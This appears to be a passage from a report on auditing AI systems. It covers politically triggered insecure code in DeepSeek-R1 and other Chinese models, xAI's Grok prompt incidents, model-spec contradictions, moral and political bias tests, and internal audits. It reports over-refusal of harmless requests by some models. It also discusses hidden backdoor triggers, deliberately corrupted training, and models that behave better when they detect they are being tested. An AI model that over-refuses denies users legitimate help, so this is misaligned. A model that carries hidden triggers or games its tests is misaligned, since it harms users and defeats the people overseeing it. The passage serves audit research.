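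*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an academic test in which DeepSeek-R1 answered 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China and, as matched controls, 100 on subjects sensitive in the United States. Its answers differed significantly from those of other models only on the Chinese subjects. Most of the other models were Western, and the researchers note that a different comparison group could change the result.

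Using too few control questions can make an audit's results misleading. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) screened 46 models from 28 developers with pairs of questions, one on a subject sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party and one on a Western parallel. With eight pairs, eight models seemed to censor the Western subjects more than the Chinese ones. With 32 pairs, this pattern disappeared, and the remaining censorship of Chinese subjects was concentrated in models from Chinese developers.

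The language of the question also affects the results. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in November 2025, its answers matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. An auditor who tested it only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

The behaviour is therefore real and unlikely to be entirely accidental. Chinese rules require AI services to follow "core socialist values", so a developer that trains a model to avoid certain subjects may be applying a published principle. It is less clear that the rules require this of exported models. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports that they exempt research and applications that do not serve the public in mainland China, and that they contain no specific provision on publishing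 weights.

CAISI's later reports on Chinese models concentrate on what the models can do. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro for capability and cost. The model was roughly level with American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks its developer chose, but about eight months behind on those CAISI had fixed in advance. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and its willingness to help with them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) adds tests of safeguards and of resistance to hijacking, and no publicly available attack hijacked GLM-5.2. None of these three evaluations included a search for hidden triggers, so a good result in them is not evidence that a model has no such triggers.

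### Politically sensitive words and insecure code

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test of whether DeepSeek-R1 writes slightly worse software for some customers than for others. Such a difference is much harder to notice than a chatbot's censorship, which anyone can find by asking the right question. CrowdStrike sells cybersecurity products, so it gains from public concern about insecure code, but it published much of its method.

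The company gave the model 50 programming tasks and changed only a phrase in the system prompt. The plain version told the model it was an assistant that generates code. Other versions added a client or a place, for example an industrial control system based in Tibet, but the program had to do the same thing. The company ran each task five times with each of the 121 versions of the prompt, for a total of 30,250 answers per model.

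When the prompt contained no such phrase, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the prompt mentioned the control system in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, so 68 programs were vulnerable, compared with about 48 at the usual rate. If the 19% also comes from 250 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 1 to 16 percentage points. Among 121 versions, a few would differ this much by chance. However, CrowdStrike also reports significantly less secure code when the prompt mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs (a mostly Muslim minority in China) or Falun Gong (a religious movement that China bans). These three subjects have so much in common that chance alone is unlikely to explain the results.

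A language model scored the code. A CrowdStrike employee checked 85 of the scores and found that the model had identified vulnerable code correctly 91% of the time. If the model made the same errors for every client, the true gap would be larger than the measured one. But if it judged code that mentioned Tibet more harshly, its errors could have created a gap.

In a follow-up, the company asked R1 to build a complete web application for Uyghur users. Every version had severe flaws. One let anyone open the administrator's page and see users' data. Websites for a football fan club, which served as the control, had much milder flaws.

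The main test was well controlled, because only the phrase changed. But CrowdStrike left out two comparisons that would have helped explain the result. Some of its phrases described clients run by the Islamic State, but it did not publish the results for these. If that code was just as weak, R1 may write worse code for any group it associates with trouble. CrowdStrike also did not say how much the same phrases affected the Western models it tested.

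R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. In some of these cases, its written reasoning contained a detailed plan for the program, but the model then answered only that it could not help. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights without any outside filter, so the refusals must come from the weights.

### Two follow-up tests by other companies

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports a similar test of four Chinese models and one American one. Booz Allen, a US government contractor, recommends banning Chinese models from government work. Luria's *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (2026) describes a test by Hirundo, a company that modifies AI models to remove unwanted behaviour. Neither test exactly replicates CrowdStrike's, because neither used DeepSeek-R1.

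| | CrowdStrike | Booz Allen | Luria |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | DeepSeek-R1 (main results) | DeepSeek V4-Pro, MiniMax M2.5, Qwen3-Coder, Kimi K2.5, Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3-Coder |
| **Comparison** | No client, or a control system in Tibet | No client, or a US federal agency | A Chinese or a US defence contractor |
| **Measure** | Scores from a language model | Several scoring methods | Working attacks on the finished application |
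| **Result** | 19% and 27.2% vulnerable | Vulnerability score up 130% for Qwen3-Coder; up 20%, up 5% and unchanged for the other Chinese models; down 18% for Claude | 59% and 70% open to attack |

Booz Allen's large figure for Qwen3-Coder warrants caution. The models refused so often that only 1,016 of the study's 3,389 runs produced code that the company scored. Five models, eight tasks and 27 phrases make 1,080 combinations, so an even spread would give fewer than one scored program per combination. The company repeated key tests up to 15 times, but its charts do not show the number of programs behind each percentage. Some of its longer prompts were also poorly matched. The neutral one was only an instruction to build the project, while the one for an American defence contractor required hardened code that meets named security standards.

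Booz Allen wrote versions of the same tasks about Russia to see whether refusals were specific to China. The company states that the Chinese models always refused the version about China and always accepted the one about Russia. This is hard to reconcile with its own chart, in which no model refused more than 80% of the tasks related to China.

Hirundo's measure was better because a judge's bias can hardly affect whether an attack on a running program succeeds. Hirundo had the model build the same web service 190 times for each contractor. The gap of 11 percentage points has a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 21. But Hirundo tested only one task, and *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* notes that the company chose it because it had shown the clearest gap among 11 tasks in a small trial. As of 1 November 2026, the same article had found no independent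 replication.

Hirundo then trained the model further to remove its alignment with the Communist Party, and the gap between the two contractors was no longer significant. This suggests the political training and the insecure code are connected. However, the modified model still wrote weaker code for the American contractor than for a neutral client, so part of the effect may come from the type of customer.

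Luria calls the earlier findings "early evidence of backdoors", a stronger claim than the companies behind them make. Booz Allen writes that it has no proof that the flaws are intentional, and CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Hirundo acknowledges in an appendix that its study cannot show whether anyone created the gap deliberately. Together, the three tests make it fairly likely that the stated customer affects the security of some models' code, but they are much weaker evidence about the size of the effect or its cause.

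### Grok's prompt and Elon Musk's opinions

*DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) suggests that the question of whose views a model serves also arises for American products. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X. In February 2025, users discovered an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A co-founder of xAI said that an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it.

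On 14 May 2025 Grok began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects, including baseball. Users noticed at once because the replies were public. The next day xAI announced that somebody, whom it did not name, had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to the prompt, directing Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, tighten its reviews and set up a team to monitor the answers around the clock.

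Nobody disputed that this behaviour was real. There was no formal control, but the sudden start and the irrelevance of the remarks served the same purpose. Intent is also clearer than in the DeepSeek case, because someone had to write the instruction in the prompt. Outsiders could not establish whether that person acted alone. xAI's access logs and internal messages might show this, but the public had only the company's account. A test of the underlying model would not have found the fault, which was in the prompt.

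The third case emerged in July 2025, within days of the release of Grok 4. Users saw in the product's summary of the model's reasoning that Grok sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. Simon Willison, a software developer, reproduced this by asking which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The system prompt, as Grok reported it, contained no instruction to look up Musk's views, and Willison concluded that the behaviour was probably unintended. He also noted that asking whom "one" should support could lead to a different kind of answer.

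That change of wording is a simple matched control, and it fits xAI's explanation. The company said the model reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinion of its own but came from xAI, so it looked for what the company or Musk had said. xAI then added an instruction to the model's prompt not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company. The evidence does not rule out other explanations, such as training that rewarded answers Musk would like, but records of that training could settle the matter.

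*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a deployed model that systematically consulted one individual's views, and treats this as a reason to study secret loyalties. It names neither the model nor the person. If the model was Grok, the case shows that a model can defer to a person without anyone having planted a loyalty. It also shows how much detection can depend on luck, because users caught Grok through a visible search, and a model that had absorbed the same opinions in training could have expressed them without searching.

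### One observation, three explanations

A behavioural test can show that R1 writes weaker code for a client in Tibet, but that behaviour could have arisen in at least three different ways.

| Explanation | What would have happened | Record that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| **Deliberate corruption** | Someone trained the model to write insecure code for certain clients. | Training examples that pair those clients with insecure code, and logs showing who added them |
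| **Flawed principle** | The developer told the model not to help groups that the government opposes. The model applies the rule by refusing or by making less effort. | Written rules or scoring instructions that treat such groups as undeserving of help |
| **Unintended side effect** | The developer trained the model only to give approved political answers. It came to associate the groups with bad things, and this affected its code. | Political training data without any code, and saved copies of the model in which the gap appears only after that training |

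CrowdStrike favours the side-effect explanation and suggests emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of behaviour makes a model behave badly in other areas. Experiments make this mechanism plausible. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained models on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. The models seemed well behaved in standard tests but gave more harmful answers when a system prompt mentioned coding. The prompt acted as an unintended trigger. The researchers saw this in two OpenAI models and in DeepSeek-V3.1. However, training on bad code led to bad answers in this experiment, and R1's training would have had to work in the opposite direction.

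Other evidence fits the explanation that the model has a flawed principle. In its reasoning about Falun Gong, R1 sometimes wrote that helping the group might be against policies. Booz Allen found a similar remark by MiniMax M2.5, which stated a rule against military assistance and then wrote the code anyway, with more errors than usual. A model whose reasoning wavers between refusing and helping might make more mistakes. One transcript is not enough to establish this, and the reasons a model writes down may not be the real cause of its behavior.

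Deliberate corruption fits these numbers less well. A saboteur could not rely on a backdoor that raises the rate of vulnerable code from 19% to 27%, because most of the programs would still be secure. But such a small effect would be easy to deny, and a single customer would not notice it.

Hirundo's experiment does not distinguish between these explanations either, because removing the political training might close the gap whichever of the three is true. Even a deliberate trigger could depend on the same associations.

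An investigator would first examine the saved copies. If the gap was already there after pretraining, it probably came from ordinary text about Tibet. If it appeared later, the investigator would need the data and scoring instructions from that stage to tell whether a rule or sabotage caused it. Some of this information may exist outside the company, because Chinese law requires providers to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities, but that does not help a foreign customer.

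### What makes outside testing difficult

Developers can change a product without telling anyone. If a second tester then fails to reproduce a result, the first may have made a mistake or the company may have corrected the fault. Grok's remarks about South Africa lasted less than a day, and users' screenshots were important evidence. Testers can protect themselves by saving every answer with its date and version name, although the product may change under the same version name.

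System prompts are often secret. An outsider can try to get a chatbot to reveal its prompt, but the chatbot may omit or invent parts. When a company publishes the prompt, as xAI promised to do, outsiders still need a way to confirm that the published text is the one in use.

The version that outsiders test may also differ from the one that customers use. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* found that DeepSeek-R1 hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not give the unusual answers on Chinese subjects. A provider can add filters, change the prompt or run a compressed copy of the model, and a tester who sees only the answers cannot easily tell which of these made the difference. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights itself in 2025 instead of using the company's service. CAISI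 warns that tests of GLM-5.2 on the developer's own service might give different results, especially on security. It used the compressed version that the developer seemed to serve and checked its set-up by reproducing two of the developer's benchmark scores, which can rule out a faulty installation but not a dormant backdoor.

A customer may not know which model is inside a product. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's committee on competition with China, warns that a company can download a model, adapt and rename it, and build it into products that do not disclose its origin. The committees argue for American alternatives and are openly hostile to Chinese developers, but other research supports this warning. *Think You’ve Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) describes research by the network company Cisco showing that a country-of-origin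 label can hide which models a product descends from and what behaviour it inherited. CrowdStrike found the same slant, often more extreme, in a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. The hospital could buy its assistant from a local supplier and still inherit a fault from a developer it has never heard of.

Contracts and laws also make outside testing harder. Providers' terms of use often forbid reverse engineering or bypassing safeguards, which rules out some ordinary audit techniques, and a tester who breaks the terms may lose the account. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports on a workshop where many speakers wanted "safe harbours", or legal and technical protection for outsiders who test in good faith. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, which works on laws affecting security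 researchers, said that existing protections cover tests of software security and should explicitly extend to faults such as bias and harmful output. Without that extension, someone testing whether a purchasing assistant favours one manufacturer might not be protected, because favouritism is not usually considered a security flaw.

Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, added at the workshop that testers have no settled procedure for reporting what they find. If the fault lies in a model that many companies use in their products, it is unclear whether to tell the model's developer, the companies or both. Deborah Raji, who studies AI audits, said that auditors also lack protection against retaliation.

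Outsiders can avoid some of these problems by collecting real conversations from users who agree to share them. Diakopoulos argues that donated data reflects real experience better than simulated users do. It also records the product as people used it, with its actual prompt and filters. But the users who volunteer may not be typical, and without a matched control, testers can use the conversations only as hints about where to test.

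### What open weights add

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. The downloaded file stays the same, so a second team can test exactly what the first team tested, without an account that the developer can close. Access to the weights allowed CrowdStrike to rule out an outside filter, and allowed Hirundo to change the model and see whether the gap closed. Researchers can also study the model's internal features. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a method that compares these features in two different models. The method found features linked to alignment with the Chinese government in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, and the researchers wrote 30 neutral questions on sensitive subjects to measure how those features affect the answers. Outsiders normally need privileged access from the company to do this with a closed model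 such as Grok.

However, developers often publish a model's weights without its training records. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek as saying that it trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1, on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of the pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. This gives the general kinds of source, but an investigator would need the individual examples, including those from the later training that turned the base model into R1.

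The base model is also public, so outsiders could start by repeating CrowdStrike's test on it. Base models do not reliably follow instructions, so outsiders would have to train it to do so before testing, and that training might itself affect the security of its code. If the gap appeared in the base model, that would point to pretraining. If it did not, the more likely source would be the later training stages, whose data DeepSeek has not released.

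## Testing whether a system's principles are sound

A system with no backdoor or secret loyalty can still treat people badly if its developer gave it bad rules. An auditor judging a system's written principles has three separate questions to answer: whether the principles are clear and consistent, whether the model follows them, and whether they are good.

### A lending rule that works exactly as written

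Suppose a bank uses an AI assistant to decide on small loans. The assistant's written principles require it to refuse anyone who has spent more than six months out of work in the past three years. Over a year, 10,000 applicants meet all the bank's other requirements, and half of them are women. Of these applicants, 1,000 have been out of work for that long, and 800 of those are women, mostly mothers who stayed at home with a young child. The assistant refuses all 1,000 and approves the other 9,000.

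The rule is clear and doesn't conflict with the bank's other rules. The assistant has applied it 10,000 times without a mistake, so the 95% upper bound on its error rate is 0.03%. But the assistant refused 16% of the women and 4% of the men. If the bank's older records show that people with and without a break repaid their loans equally often, the assistant is refusing four times as large a share of women as of men because of a rule that doesn't save the bank money.

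A matched control would miss the problem. If the auditor changes an applicant's name and sex but not the employment history, the decision stays the same because the assistant ignores sex. The auditor has to read the rule and compare its effects on real groups of applicants. Training the assistant to follow its principles more faithfully would not fix the problem, since it already follows them perfectly.

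### Many systems have no published principles

Auditors can examine a rule only if they have access to it. Outsiders could object to Grok's instruction to ignore sources critical of Elon Musk only because users had discovered it. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which only three of ten leading developers disclosed which uses of their models they permitted, restricted and prohibited. Six months later, 12 of 14 developers disclosed which behaviours they allowed, in reports they compiled themselves, but few had published detailed principles. Fear of liability may be one reason, because a detailed promise is easier to enforce in court than a vague one.

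Two of the most detailed public documents are OpenAI's Model Spec and the new constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2026. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that people need a clear public framework for how AI systems should behave, and presents the Model Spec as OpenAI's framework. Both documents concern the underlying models. A bank that builds its assistant on one of these models adds its own instructions, which loan applicants normally cannot read.

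### Looking for contradictions

Two rules that each seem reasonable can conflict in the same situation. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for such conflicts by looking at where models disagree. They started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty". Language models then wrote user requests that set two of these values against each other, including versions in which the user clearly favoured one side. This produced over 410,000 scenarios, and the researchers kept about 300,000 that differed enough from one another.

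Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model rated how strongly each answer favoured each value, on a scale from 0 to 6. In more than 70,000 scenarios, most of the models diverged substantially.

Zhang and colleagues then had three models judge the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. In 1.1% of a random sample of 1,000 scenarios, a majority of the judges found fault with all five models' answers. In a sample of only scenarios on which OpenAI's models strongly disagreed, the figure was 5.1%. Some of these cases revealed contradictions in the document. For example, when a user requested information with both dangerous and legitimate uses, the safety rules could conflict with a principle of assuming good intentions.

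The judges often disagreed. Each pair gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of answers, and overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one case, a model refused a user's request to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang and emojis. One judge thought the refusal was right, and another thought the Model Spec allowed users to transform their own text. Zhang and colleagues attribute most such disagreements to different readings of the document rather than carelessness.

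Disagreement among the judges is useful evidence that the wording is unclear, but it also makes the violation rates unreliable. In the scenarios with the most disagreement, all five models failed 9.7% of the time when a majority of judges had to object, and 49.4% of the time when one judge's objection was enough.

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, object that behaviour is only indirect evidence about a document. Models may disagree because their training differed, or because developers trained them on different versions of the principles. And if every model resolves a contradiction in the same way, there is no disagreement to notice. They therefore audited the text itself, using the Model Spec of 18 August 2026:

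1. They divided the document into 405 rules and recorded when each rule applies, what it requires and how much authority it has. Rules with more authority override those with less.
2. They sorted related rules of equal authority into 32 groups.
3. They had Claude Opus 5 search each group five times for contradictions. Each report had to describe a concrete situation in which both rules apply, explain why no answer could satisfy both, and show that nothing else in the document settles the matter.
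4. Two reviewers checked each report independently and discussed any disagreements.

The search produced 13 possible contradictions, and the reviewers confirmed five. In one, a program asks the model to translate "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" and return only the translation. One rule requires the model to follow such instructions without comment, but another requires it to point out false premises. In a second case, a user wants a fictional monologue in favour of slavery. A rule about creative writing forbids adding a condemnation, but a rule about human rights violations requires one. Xie and colleagues reported the five cases to OpenAI, which responded positively and began discussing them internally.

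Requiring detailed evidence made a large difference. When the researchers asked the model for contradictions in the same groups of rules without requiring that evidence, it reported 221, of which the reviewers confirmed three. Even the confirmed cases are open to argument. In one, a mother who has put her child at risk asks for reassurance that she isn't a bad mother. One rule permits polite reassurance and another forbids flattery, but a model can follow both by declining to reassure her.

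Nobody knows how many contradictions the search missed, and it was not designed to find rules that are merely vague. Xie and colleagues expect their method to work on Anthropic's constitution too, but they have not tried it. The results might look different, because Anthropic relies more on the model's own moral reasoning and OpenAI more on legalistic rules, at least according to the philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*

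### Checking whether the model follows its principles

Ahmed and colleagues propose that, at a minimum, a developer's model should follow the developer's principles when the developer's own model is the judge. They took 118 statements from OpenAI's April 2025 Model Spec, Anthropic's 2023 constitution and a set of rules Google researchers published in 2022. GPT-4.1 wrote test prompts for each statement, and the researchers kept 20 per statement, or 2,360 in total. They tested 16 models from six developers.

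Anthropic's models followed their own principles in 82% of cases, OpenAI's in 76% and Google's in 64%. A model might judge models from the same developer too leniently, but the scores changed little when the researchers averaged the verdicts of judges from all three companies. People checked only a small random sample of the prompts. The researchers also chose prompts that would produce both good and bad answers, so the percentages do not show how often the models break their principles in ordinary use. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced both documents.

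Developers also run such tests themselves. Guo and Wolfe (2026) released OpenAI's test suite in March in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. They call the Model Spec a "north star" towards which the company keeps adjusting its systems. Because the Spec is a target, readers need the test results to know how far a model falls short of it. Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should report these results and explain how they get their models to follow the document.

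A low score can reflect a problem with the rule or the judging rather than with the model. Most models scored poorly on an OpenAI rule about preventing imminent harm because they explained how to perform CPR in an emergency. The rule required them to admit their lack of expertise and give only generic advice. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the low scores to the rule's wording and the judges' literal reading of it. Training a model to score better on this rule could have made it less useful in a cardiac arrest.

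A model can also be too obedient. Lazar describes an experiment in which users asked for help getting round unjust, illegitimate or absurd rules when helping would harm nobody. The controls were requests that a model would clearly be justified in refusing. OpenAI's models refused both kinds at nearly the same high rate, while xAI's Grok was willing to help with many of both. Claude and Google's Gemini distinguished between them better. Lazar thinks the OpenAI models' behaviour probably comes from the Model Spec. If so, these refusals would pass a test of whether the models follow that document. But Lazar's team had to decide which rules deserved obedience, and OpenAI might disagree with its choices.

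### Measuring moral competence

An auditor could ask whether a model can recognise a bad rule, instead of judging each rule. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and other researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities distinguish moral performance, which is giving morally acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that matter morally.

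According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of a co-author's university, ordinary tests cannot establish competence because models have probably seen the standard dilemmas and the commentary on them. Testers need new dilemmas and should vary each one, changing some details that matter morally and some that do not. For example, deceiving a spouse is more acceptable if it is part of planning a surprise party, but not if it happens on a Tuesday. A competent lending assistant should likewise consider an applicant's repayment history and ignore the day of the week.

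Small changes in presentation have affected the results of many earlier tests. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' verdicts could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements did not hold up. Haas and colleagues cite a case in which models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended.

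Sophisticated language is not good evidence of competence. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* reports a 2026 study in which 13 models used the vocabulary of the highest stages of human moral development whatever the dilemma. Some models justified one action and then chose another.

The choice of task can also make the same models look good or bad. For the MoReBench dataset, philosophers wrote detailed marking schemes for 1,000 moral cases, and the best models' answers earned about 60% to 70% of the marks. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), by Lazar's group, had models write the marking schemes instead. Scored the same way, the models reached up to 89%. Lazar concludes that reasoning well about short written cases is a solved or solvable problem.

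Real loan files are much messier than these cases. *Discerning What Matters*, by Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, found that people rated models' moral analyses at least as highly as other people's, but that the models did worse by comparison when the researchers added irrelevant detail. That test had only 12 cases, and Lazar reports that irrelevant material did not distract newer models in a test with 1,000 cases. Even a model that reasons well may not act accordingly. The bank's assistant might explain why it is unfair to penalise parents, and then refuse a mother's application because she has children.

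### Measuring political slant

Researchers usually measure a model's politics by giving it a questionnaire, and most find that models lean left. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, found the same for six leading models on three questionnaires. They then repeated the questions, changing only what the askers said about themselves. The table shows the results for 500 questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most.

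| Who asks | Share of answers closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' |
|---|---|
| No identity given | 70% to 77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85% to 93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14% to 43% |

The researchers also asked the models what answer the person wanted to hear. With no identity given, the models chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time, and most described the likely questioner as a researcher, pollster or academic. The left-leaning scores may therefore partly reflect models tailoring their answers to the auditor, although models may explain their own answers incorrectly. Either way, one score cannot describe how a model responds to all its users.

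The scale also has problems. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave eight small and medium-sized open models the Political Compass Test, which uses people's views on 62 statements to place them on an economic and a social axis. They used 14 languages and 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other details. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format all significantly affected the scores.

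Random answers to the Political Compass test put a model near the centre, so a centrist score may mean only that the model's answers don't depend on the questions. The centre also isn't neutral, because the test dates from 2001 and what counts as moderate varies between countries and over time.

In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen and Elderson Nosti (2026) ask models how they would vote on real parliamentary proposals and compare the answers with the parties' actual votes. This shows which parties a model resembles, but not which party, if any, it ought to resemble.

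### Does an audit of principles only enforce the auditor's values?

As with the hospital assistant's price rule, a verdict on the bank's rule depends on a standard that people may dispute. Suppose the bank's records had shown that 4% of borrowers with a career break failed to repay, compared with 3% of the others. The bank and the auditor could accept these figures and still disagree about the rule. The bank could defend it as prudent, and the auditor could answer that a difference of one percentage point does not justify refusing women at four times the rate of men.

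A common objection to auditing principles is that no neutral standard exists, so an auditor who fails a system is imposing one set of values on people who may hold another. On this view, compulsory audits would force every developer to adopt the auditor's values. Zhang and colleagues partly agree, writing that in complex ethical trade-offs "a truly neutral position may not exist". Governments that write neutrality into their purchasing rules, as the United States has done, face the same difficulty.

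In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show how auditors can write their own standard. With advice from psychologists and safety practitioners, they wrote a code to stop chatbots from encouraging unhealthy attachment. It forbids flattery, claims to have feelings, and the use of "we" to imply that the chatbot is human. They tested 26 models on 969 opening messages, which were based on real conversations and selected because they tended to provoke violations. Grok-4.7 broke the code in 13.8% of checks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 28.6%. The ranking of models hardly changed when a different model acted as judge, so the measurement is fairly stable. But that does not show that the code is right, since someone who wants a warm companion may prefer some of the behaviour it forbids.

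The objection limits what an auditor can conclude, but the audit is still useful. The bank's assistant refuses 16% of women and 4% of men whatever anyone thinks of the rule, and the bank may not have known this. Cancelling the audit would not protect applicants from other people's values, because the rule already imposes the bank's values on them.

Auditors can test a model for consistency without agreeing on the right answers. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes judging a model by the structure of its moral judgements before anyone decides what those judgements should be. Lazar's group tried this by writing seven versions of a statement, each describing a better outcome than the last, and checking whether a model increasingly preferred them to a fixed alternative. The best models scored 70% to 80% for coherence, compared with 10% for a base model. Inconsistency is a fault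 under almost any set of values, but a consistent model can still have flawed principles. The bank's assistant would pass a consistency test because it treats every applicant with a career break alike.

Lazar also asks whether an answer is well reasoned and falls within a socially acceptable range. This allows for several right answers, but someone still has to decide where the range ends. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes a test that uses 200 ambiguous dilemmas and scores how well a model defends its verdict against critical questions, not the verdict itself. A model that argues well could therefore score highly while defending a bad rule.

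If developers disclose their principles, users can judge them for themselves. If the bank published its rule, campaigners could challenge it. But an applicant who needs a loan may have no other lender, and few people will work out from one sentence about employment that the rule affects women four times as often.

An auditor can also use a standard that has more authority than a personal opinion. Diakopoulos mentions regulations, standards bodies and ethical principles as possible sources. For a lending system, a legal ban on sex discrimination would be an obvious choice, and in some countries it might cover rules that never mention sex but have unequal effects. But laws differ between countries and do not cover many of the choices a chatbot makes. They can also be part of the problem, since a model that avoids discussing Tibet may be complying with Chinese law.

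Public consultation could fill some of the gaps. Guo and Wolfe write that OpenAI revises the Model Spec as it collects community feedback, although the company still decides which suggestions to accept. Organisers of a consultation also have to decide which public to ask. Haas and colleagues suggest that the world may need an international effort to develop tests for different cultures. Even a well-run consultation can produce an unfair rule, because a majority may approve of something that harms a minority. Most of the bank's customers, for example, have never had a career break and might welcome a rule that they think keeps their interest rates low.

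Finally, an auditor can publish a profile instead of a pass mark. Törnberg and Schimmel recommend this for political slant, with separate results for different kinds of user. Huang and colleagues' study shows why a breakdown is useful. Grok-4.7 had the lowest violation rate overall, but when users showed signs of treating it as a real person, it failed in 53.1% of the relevant checks to disclose that it was an AI. A profile of the bank's assistant could give refusal rates for women and men, repayment rates with and without a career break, and the estimated cost of dropping the rule. Readers could then apply their own standards. But the auditor still chooses what to measure, and a profile that did not separate women from men would not show the problem. The bank or its regulator would also still have to decide whether to keep the rule.

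## Audits carried out inside AI companies

Outsiders could not determine why DeepSeek-R1 wrote weaker code for some clients, or why Grok looked up Elon Musk's posts, because they had no access to the training records. An auditor working inside the company could ask for those records. During 2026, several leading developers let outside evaluators examine unreleased models and internal documents. So far these evaluators have mostly looked for models that misbehave on their own rather than models that someone has corrupted.

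### What an auditor can see from inside

Companies often use a new model internally long before they release it. A model with a hidden fault could do damage in that time, for example by corrupting its successor. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version come too late to catch such problems. Much of the risk also depends on how the company runs a model, including whether its monitors cover every use, which a test of the model alone cannot show.

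Auditors inside a company may also get to read a model's raw reasoning (the full text it writes before answering) and interview staff. An engineer might mention that a dataset arrived late and skipped the usual checks, which an auditor would not have known to ask about. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots".

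In 2024, Casper and colleagues set out the technical argument for deeper access. With black-box access, an auditor cannot study the parts of a system separately. If the hospital's purchasing assistant refuses to discuss a pump's safety record, the refusal could come from the model or from a filter around it. Asking the assistant why it refused helps little, because models' explanations often do not match how they reached an answer.

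White-box access can provide evidence from a model's internal activity. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may tailor its answers to a user's politics. Suppose an auditor trains a classifier on the model's internal activity to tell conservative users from liberal ones, and the classifier fails. That would be stronger evidence against tailoring than a set of even-handed answers, although the classifier might be too weak to find the signal. Apollo Research (2026) adds that white-box access has become more important because models can detect when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less informative.

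Training records let an auditor trace a problem to its source. Casper and colleagues cite two audits that found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material in widely used public datasets after earlier checks had missed it. An auditor can also use the records to see what a developer did when its own tests revealed a fault.

Later experiments support giving auditors access to records more strongly than giving them access to weights. White-box tools helped little with the hardest models in AuditBench, and only the teams with training data succeeded in the blind audit of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

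*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* is more cautious about deeper access. It notes that black-box access carries fewer risks, and asks in which contexts an auditor needs more. Testing for hidden corruption is probably one of them, because black-box tests will rarely include the input that triggers the corrupt behavior.

### Preventing leaks

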